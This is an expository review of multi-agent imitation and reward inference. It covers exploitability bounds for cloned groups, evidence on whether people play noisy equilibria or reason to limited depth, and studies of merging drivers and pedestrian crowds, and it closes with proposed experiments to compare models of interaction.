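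$$\text{exploitability}\le\frac{2n\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here exploitability is the most that any one agent can gain by deviating. An agent's error in a state is the sum of the absolute differences between its learned and demonstrated action probabilities. Each agent's error is averaged over the states that the demonstrators visit, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest of these averages. With two agents, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, exploitability is at most 4 points out of a possible 20. With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is 400 points, which is uninformative because exploitability cannot exceed 200.

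This bound doesn't require recordings of every state, because no agent can do better than its demonstrated policy, so none has a reason to seek out unfamiliar states. But the bound doesn't apply when agents depend on one another in the way that makes groups hard to imitate. In the box game, going left is not a dominant strategy for Rob, because it is only worthwhile if Alice goes left too.

For other games, Bergerault and colleagues add a term $\delta(\varepsilon)$ to the numerator. This term is an upper bound on how much an agent's best response can change in the demonstrated states when the other agents' policies change by $\varepsilon$. If the best response changes by a total of 0.1 in action probabilities and $\gamma=0.9$, the term adds 10 points, half of the possible maximum. In the button game, even an exact copy changes Alice's best response at the start from button 1 to button 2,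 so $\delta(0)$ is not zero and the bound never falls to zero.

Bergerault and colleagues suggest that rewarding randomness in the agents' choices would make best responses change more gradually, as they do in the noisy equilibrium models.

### When matching returns is enough

Many groups have no members who would deviate for their own gain, such as warehouse robots that are all controlled by one company. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the value gap can be a reasonable objective for such agents, and joint versions of ordinary imitation methods reduce it efficiently.

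Rare deviations may not matter much either. If Alice tried the side room by chance in one game out of a hundred, her 8-point gain would average out to 0.08 points per game. The theory also assumes the worst case, in which the deviating agent knows the copy's policy and responds perfectly. A real driver would first have to discover that ignoring the app would help them.

But a driver who finds a shortcut will probably use it again and tell others, so a deviation rate measured before anyone found it is a poor predictor of the rate afterwards. An opponent also doesn't need to know the copy's policy to beat it. In Connect Four, the cloned player lost or drew every game against a slightly noisy solver that simply played well. Some of those losses may have come from the clone's own mistakes, since one wrong move can lose the forced win.

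In traffic simulation, the self-driving car under test may behave unlike any driver in the recordings, and the simulated drivers must respond to it. The simulated drivers themselves won't deviate, because engineers control them. If engineers also train the car in the simulator, it will learn whatever works against the simulated drivers. For example, if they always brake when someone cuts in, the car could learn to cut in.

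Low regret also doesn't protect a group against accidents. Suppose the copies crash whenever they enter the side room. No agent would want to go there, so the regret would be zero, but Alice could still end up there by pressing the wrong button. MALICE and BLADES protect better than their regret bounds imply, because they train the copies to act as the demonstrators would after each deviation, whether or not the deviating agent gains from it.

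### Whether knowing the intents would help

A learner that knew what the demonstrators wanted might infer what they would do in a state they never visited. The costs recovered in Ren and Kamgarpour's simulated junction similarly carried over to slightly different vehicles.

Tang and colleagues give an example in which a recovered reward makes things worse. Alice and Rob each get 1 point if both choose the first action, 2 points if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. The demonstrators always choose the first, which is an equilibrium because neither gains by switching alone. A learner could wrongly infer that both kinds of match are worth 1 point, which fits the demonstrations equally well. With those payoffs, it is also an equilibrium for each agent to toss a coin. If the learned agents do this, they earn 0.75 points on average under the true payoffs, and either could earn 1 point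 by always choosing the second action. Their regret, the most either could gain by deviating alone, is therefore 0.25, whereas plain cloning would have kept it at zero. Even with the true payoffs, the learner would need to know which equilibrium the group plays.

A recovered intent also helps only if it links new states to recorded ones. A table with a separate reward for each state gives no information about the second corridor in the button game, because nobody went there. An intent such as "Rob wants to carry boxes with Alice" applies to new positions, much as a good feature does in a linear game. The grid and board game experiments don't test this, because their learners copy actions without inferring anyone's intent.

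Researchers could test this directly with the box game by recording pairs of people playing normally, then training four models on the recordings: a joint clone, a model of lasting rewards, a model of changing subgoals, and a model in which Rob infers Alice's target. The clone would use the same features as the other models and a network of similar size, so that any advantage they had over it would come from modeling intents.

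New players would then play Rob alongside a scripted Alice who, at random moments, did things that never appear in the recordings, such as putting a box down halfway or walking away from one that Rob had reached. Researchers would compare the probability each model gave to the players' actual responses, separately for states that resemble the recordings and states that don't.

In some games, the player would also see a message that Alice's button had jammed. This would help separate players who react to her movements from those who respond to what they think she wants.

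Good predictions wouldn't prove that the copied group resists exploitation. To test that, researchers could train a new partner to maximise its own score against each copied Rob and measure how much more it scored than a partner that behaved as in the recordings. Repeating the test with real players in Rob's place would show how much of that gain came from flaws in the copy and how much was also available against people.

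## Whether human demonstrators play an equilibrium

Even in a noisy equilibrium, where Rob sometimes goes to the worse box, his belief about how often Alice goes left must be correct. Methods that recover rewards from an equilibrium depend on this, because they infer what Rob wants from his choices and his assumed expectation of what Alice would do.

Several researchers doubt that people's expectations of one another are as accurate as an equilibrium requires. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, argue that people reason about one another only to a limited depth that varies from person to person. Seo and Unhelkar, like Wu and colleagues, have similar doubts about teams. The usual reply is that a noisy equilibrium already allows for mistakes and fits much of what people do.

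### How a wrong assumption distorts the inferred reward

Suppose Rob earns 3 points if he and Alice meet at the left box, 1 point if they meet at the right box, and nothing if they miss each other. Rob is a level-1 player who assumes Alice picks a side at random, so he expects 1.5 points from going left and 0.5 from going right. With $\beta=1$, he goes left 73% of the time, whatever Alice actually does.

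An observer knows that meeting on the right pays 1 point and wants to infer $x$, the payoff for meeting on the left. If the observer assumes a noisy equilibrium and Alice goes left with probability $q$, the equation is

$$q\,x-(1-q)=\ln\frac{0.73}{0.27}\approx1$$

| Alice really goes left | Inferred payoff on the left | True payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.22 | 3 |
| 70% | 1.86 | 3 |
| 50% | 3.00 | 3 |
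| 30% | 5.67 | 3 |

The estimate is right only if Alice is as random as Rob believes. If she nearly always goes left, the observer concludes that Rob can't care much about the left box, since he often goes right anyway. More recordings of the same pair would not expose the mistake, but recordings of Rob with other partners would, because the observer would infer a different payoff for the same box with each partner.

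Underestimating how much a demonstrator reasons also causes errors. If Rob has learned that Alice goes left 90% of the time and responds to that, he goes left 93% of the time. An observer who assumes he is a level-1 player then infers a payoff of 6.2 points.

Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, measured the errors in payoffs estimated from real people's play. The data came from laboratory experiments with 12 games in which each player had two actions. In each of 108 sessions, four people in one role and four in the other played one of the games for 200 rounds. Noti hid one payoff at a time, estimated it from how often the players chose each action, and compared the estimate with the true value. The payoffs ranged from 0 to 22.

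| Assumption about the players | Root mean square error | Estimates within 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Nash equilibrium | 3.41 | 69% |
| Noisy equilibrium | 2.82 | 83% |
| Each responds to a sample of 12 past choices by opponents | 2.39 | 85% |
| Each favours behaviour with low regret | 2.32 | 81% |

Regret here is how much more a player could have earned by always choosing the same action. Exact equilibrium gave significantly worse estimates than noisy equilibrium, but the differences between noisy equilibrium and the last two methods were not statistically significant. Noti also used the noise level and sample size that best fitted these same experiments when the payoffs were known. Someone inferring unknown rewards couldn't choose them this way and would probably make larger errors.

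The experiment is good evidence against assuming exact equilibrium. It doesn't test limited depth of reasoning, because Noti did not include a level-based model and 200 rounds gave the players plenty of time to learn how their opponents behaved.

### Depth of reasoning in guessing games

Much of the evidence on limited depth of reasoning comes from the guessing game, also called the beauty contest. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. A player who expects an average of 50 should choose about 33. A player who expects the others to choose 33 should choose 22, and so on. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0.

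In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had groups of 15 to 18 people play this game for a prize of 20 Deutschmarks, about $13 at the time. In the first round, the 67 people who played the two-thirds version chose 36.7 on average, and none chose 0. When the target was half the average, the mean choice was 27.1, so people took the rule into account. In both versions, almost half of the choices were close to the numbers for one or two steps of reasoning, and no more than a tenth were at three or more steps.

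The winning number in the two-thirds version was about 25, close to the choice for two steps of reasoning, so a player who could reason all the way to 0 would have done better to stop early. Müller and Schwieren (2011) tracked players' eyes and found that some apparent level-1 and level-2 players might be sophisticated reasoners allowing for others' limits.

The measured level also depends on the opponent. In the guessing games of *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, about half of the participants reasoned at least one step ahead in every condition, but participants reasoned at higher levels against other students than against computers, and at still higher levels against graduate students. A level estimated from Rob's games with Alice may therefore not hold when he plays with Carol, which is a problem if a robot will replace Alice.

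Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw the results after each one. In the two-thirds version, the groups' median choices fell from 28–35 to 3–10, much nearer the equilibrium. The players did not seem to be reasoning more deeply, because the most common choice was still about two steps below the previous round's average. A simpler rule explained the changes better: players who had aimed too high relative to the previous average aimed lower the next time, and those who had aimed too low aimed higher. On average, 73% of the changes by players who hadn't won followed this rule.

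Experienced demonstrators may therefore be near an equilibrium that none of them ever worked out, while strangers in their first game probably are not.

### What noise can explain

Laboratory researchers know the payoffs but not how carefully people choose, and this allows a noisy equilibrium to fit behaviour that comes from limited depth. Suppose again that Rob goes left 73% of the time with an Alice who goes left 90% of the time. If we know that the payoffs are 3 and 1, his choices fit a level-1 player with $\beta=1$, who is careful but wrong about Alice. They fit equally well a player who is right about her but careless, with

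$$\beta=\frac{1}{0.9\times3-0.1\times1}\approx0.38$$

If Alice goes left only 20% of the time, the two explanations make different predictions about Rob. Going right is then his better choice, so a noisy equilibrium predicts that he goes left less than half the time for every positive $\beta$. A level-1 Rob still goes left 73% of the time.

In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) combined ten sets of experiments, covering 142 games and 13,863 choices, to test which kind of model predicts people better. They fitted each model to some of the games and scored it on the others. In 82% of the games, people chose actions that have zero probability in every Nash equilibrium, so an exact equilibrium model can be scored only if it is modified to allow for errors.

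Noisy equilibrium models, in which errors that reduce a player's payoff more are rarer, did better on five data sets, and models with limited depth of reasoning did better on five others, including the combined one. The best model overall was *quantal level-k*, which combines limited depth with noisy responses. This suggests that noise and limited depth are separate features of behaviour, and that a noisy equilibrium captures only one of them. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) supports this with a model in which errors grow with each step of reasoning. In guessing games, that model outperformed the plain level-k model, which predicts peaks at 33 and 22 but not the scatter around them.

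Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected a much larger dataset of 93,460 choices by 4,673 people in 2,416 games with two actions per player. Each person played 20 different games, with a new opponent each time and no feedback. Zhu and colleagues scored the models on a scale where 0% is the accuracy of random guessing and 100% is the accuracy of a neural network trained on the choices.

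| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Level 1, with noise and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level 2, with noise that depends on the game | 96% |
| Depth and noise both depend on the game | 97% |

Once the noise could vary, letting the depth vary as well added only one percentage point. Zhu and colleagues found that in more complex games, people's choices depended less on the payoffs, and people took longer and felt less sure of their decisions. Reward inference usually assumes the same $\beta$ throughout a task. If $\beta$ is actually half as large at a complicated junction as on an open road, a method with this assumption will wrongly infer that drivers at the junction care half as much about the same difference in outcome.

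These experiments are strong evidence that people do not play an exact equilibrium in first encounters. They are weaker evidence about a team that has worked together for months, because the experiments' players had no chance to learn from one another's behaviour.

### Inferring the rewards and reasoning of merging drivers

Tian and colleagues applied quantal level-k to drivers. One car has to merge into a lane that another car occupies. Each driver's reward is a weighted sum of progress, comfort and safety, and both the weights and the drivers' levels are unknown. The method infers them together:

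1. For the current guess at the weights, compute how a driver at each level would act. Here a level-0 driver treats the other car as a stationary object.
2. For each recorded merge, give every level the same starting probability and update it after each action, as MIRL-ToM does with its reward profiles.
3. Adjust the weights to make the recorded actions more probable, averaged over the levels according to their probabilities.
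4. Return to step 1 until the weights settle.

The recordings were of real merges from the INTERACTION traffic data set, 30 for training and 15 for testing. Tian and colleagues compared their method with one that puts every driver at level 1 and another that makes one driver the leader and the other the follower. The leader-and-follower method infers each driver's reward as if the driver already knew the path the other car would take. The table shows how well each method reproduced the test merges. The distance is the average gap between the reproduced and real paths.

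| Method | Distance from real paths | Correct decisions to yield or not |
|---|---|---|
| Infers each driver's level | 10.86 | 0.93 |
| Every driver at level 1 | 17.38 | 0.73 |
| Leader and follower | 24.02 | 0.60 |

With 15 test merges, the decision scores correspond to 14, 11 and 9 correct, so the lead over the level-1 method comes from about three merges. The differences in the paths are larger and in the same direction.

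The assumption about reasoning also changed the inferred rewards. When the method inferred each driver's level, the merging driver balanced progress, comfort and safety, while the driver already in the lane cared mostly about progress and comfort. Tian and colleagues find this plausible, because drivers with right of way tend to leave safety to the others. When the method assumed every driver was at level 1, both drivers seemed to care mostly about safety and comfort. In one test merge under that assumption, both simulated drivers held back, each expecting the other to go. Nobody knows the real drivers' rewards, so we can't check which inferred rewards are closer to the truth.

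A better fit also doesn't show that the levels are real. A driver who accelerates may expect the other car to yield or may be in a hurry, and a model with a free level for each driver has more ways to explain the acceleration. The test merges guard against some of the overfitting this flexibility allows, but they came from the same scenario as the training data. Tian and colleagues noticed that drivers seemed to compete for an advantage at the start of some merges, which conflicts with the paper's assumption that levels stay fixed.

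Their results show that fixed roles and a single level for everyone were poor assumptions for these merges. But they did not test an equilibrium method, and a noisy equilibrium might have done as well as their method.

### Pedestrians in a noisy game

*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (Chandra, Karnan and colleagues, 2024) uses an equilibrium method. Each pedestrian has a private cost with its own weights on distance from the destination, closeness to others and effort. The method models interaction by making each person's cost depend on where the others are and by using a game solver to compute everyone's noisy policies together. It simulates the crowd with the current weights, compares features of each person's simulated path with the recording, adjusts that person's weights and moves on to the next person.

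The solver assumes that people keep a constant velocity between decisions. This can make its calculations fail, because nearly straight paths provide too little information about how costs change. Chandra and colleagues fix this by adjusting the matrix that sets how random each person's choices are, which makes the results somewhat less accurate. The noise in the model therefore partly reflects this adjustment rather than how carefully people walk.

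The data come from laser-scanner recordings of pedestrians at Speedway, a busy campus junction, and from five older pedestrian datasets. The table includes a single-agent method, which learns one cost function for everyone, and Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts paths without inferring rewards. Errors are in metres.

| Method | Speedway: average error | Speedway: error at the end | Older sets: average error |
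|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent inverse reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Chandra and colleagues' method | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The abstract claims more than a twofold improvement over the single-agent method on Speedway, but these figures are reductions of 35% and 25%. The improvement is more than twofold on the older datasets, which Chandra and colleagues describe as sparser. If the gain came mainly from modelling how people react to one another, we would expect it to be larger in Speedway's denser crowd. Part of the gain may instead come from giving each person private weights, which the single-agent method also lacks.

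The researchers built the Speedway data in a way that makes the role of interaction even harder to judge. After cleaning the recordings, they had 20 paths, five in each of four directions. They combined these in groups of three to make 500 scenes, so each path appears in 75 scenes on average. Unless all 20 people crossed at about the same time, many scenes contain people who never met and could not have reacted to one another. If the researchers split the data by scene, the same paths would appear in both training and testing.

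The method clearly predicts paths well, but the Speedway result is weak evidence that pedestrians play a noisy equilibrium.

### Better prediction and the right model of interaction

A model can predict better because it includes interaction and still be wrong about how people interact. Suppose Rob swerves because Alice is walking towards him. Any model that takes account of her path will probably predict his better than one that ignores it, whether Rob, in that model, predicts her path correctly, assumes she will keep walking straight, or has a new subgoal. These three models may also predict nearly the same path for Rob, because people who see each other every moment can correct a wrong expectation before it matters.

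To show that equilibrium is the right model, researchers have to compare it with other models of interaction using data from the same people. The table shows which of these models each study fitted to human choices or movements.

| Study | Noisy equilibrium | Limited depth | Hidden subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and Leyton-Brown, one-shot games | yes | yes | no |
| Noti, repeated games | yes | no | no |
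| Tian and colleagues, merging cars | no | yes | no |
| Chandra and colleagues, pedestrians | yes | no | no |
| Seo and Unhelkar, box game (BTIL) | no | no | yes |

Only Wright and Leyton-Brown compared two of the three, and their games ended after a single choice. Seo and Unhelkar did not test how well BTIL predicts a player who has a different partner.

### A test with new partners

Researchers could compare all three models directly by fitting them to the same recordings and scoring them on partners who were not in the training data. The box game could be used for this if the experimenters paid players a known amount for each box. They could then also check which model inferred the rewards correctly.

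In the example, all three models can fit Rob's first steps with Alice equally well. The noisy equilibrium does so with $\beta=0.38$ and the level-1 model with $\beta=1$. The hidden-subgoal model, like BTIL, draws each starting target as often as Rob chose it in the recordings. The table shows how often each model predicts that Rob's first step is to the left when his partner or the payment for the right-hand box changes.

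| Partner goes left | Payment on the right | Noisy equilibrium | Level 1 | Hidden subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, as in training | 1 point | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 20% | 1 point | 48% | 73% | 73% |
| 90% | 3 points | 72% | 50% | 73% |
| 20% | 3 points | 33% | 50% | 73% |

Changing Rob's partner distinguishes the noisy equilibrium from the other two models, and changing the payment as well distinguishes all three. If Rob went left in 15 of 20 games with the new partner at the old payment, that result would be about 20 times as likely under either of the other two models as under the noisy equilibrium.

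An experiment with a scripted partner tests only whether Rob learns and responds to a fixed habit. To test whether two people reach an equilibrium together, researchers would record several people in some pairings and predict their behaviour in new pairings. Each model would receive the same information about the new partner, such as recordings of that person's earlier games. The baseline would again be a clone.

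A pair's first game should be scored separately from its twentieth. Nagel's players started far from equilibrium and moved towards it within four rounds, so a model of limited-depth reasoning might best predict the first game, while a noisy equilibrium model might best predict the twentieth. In that case, the right model for a set of demonstrations would depend on how long the demonstrators had worked together.
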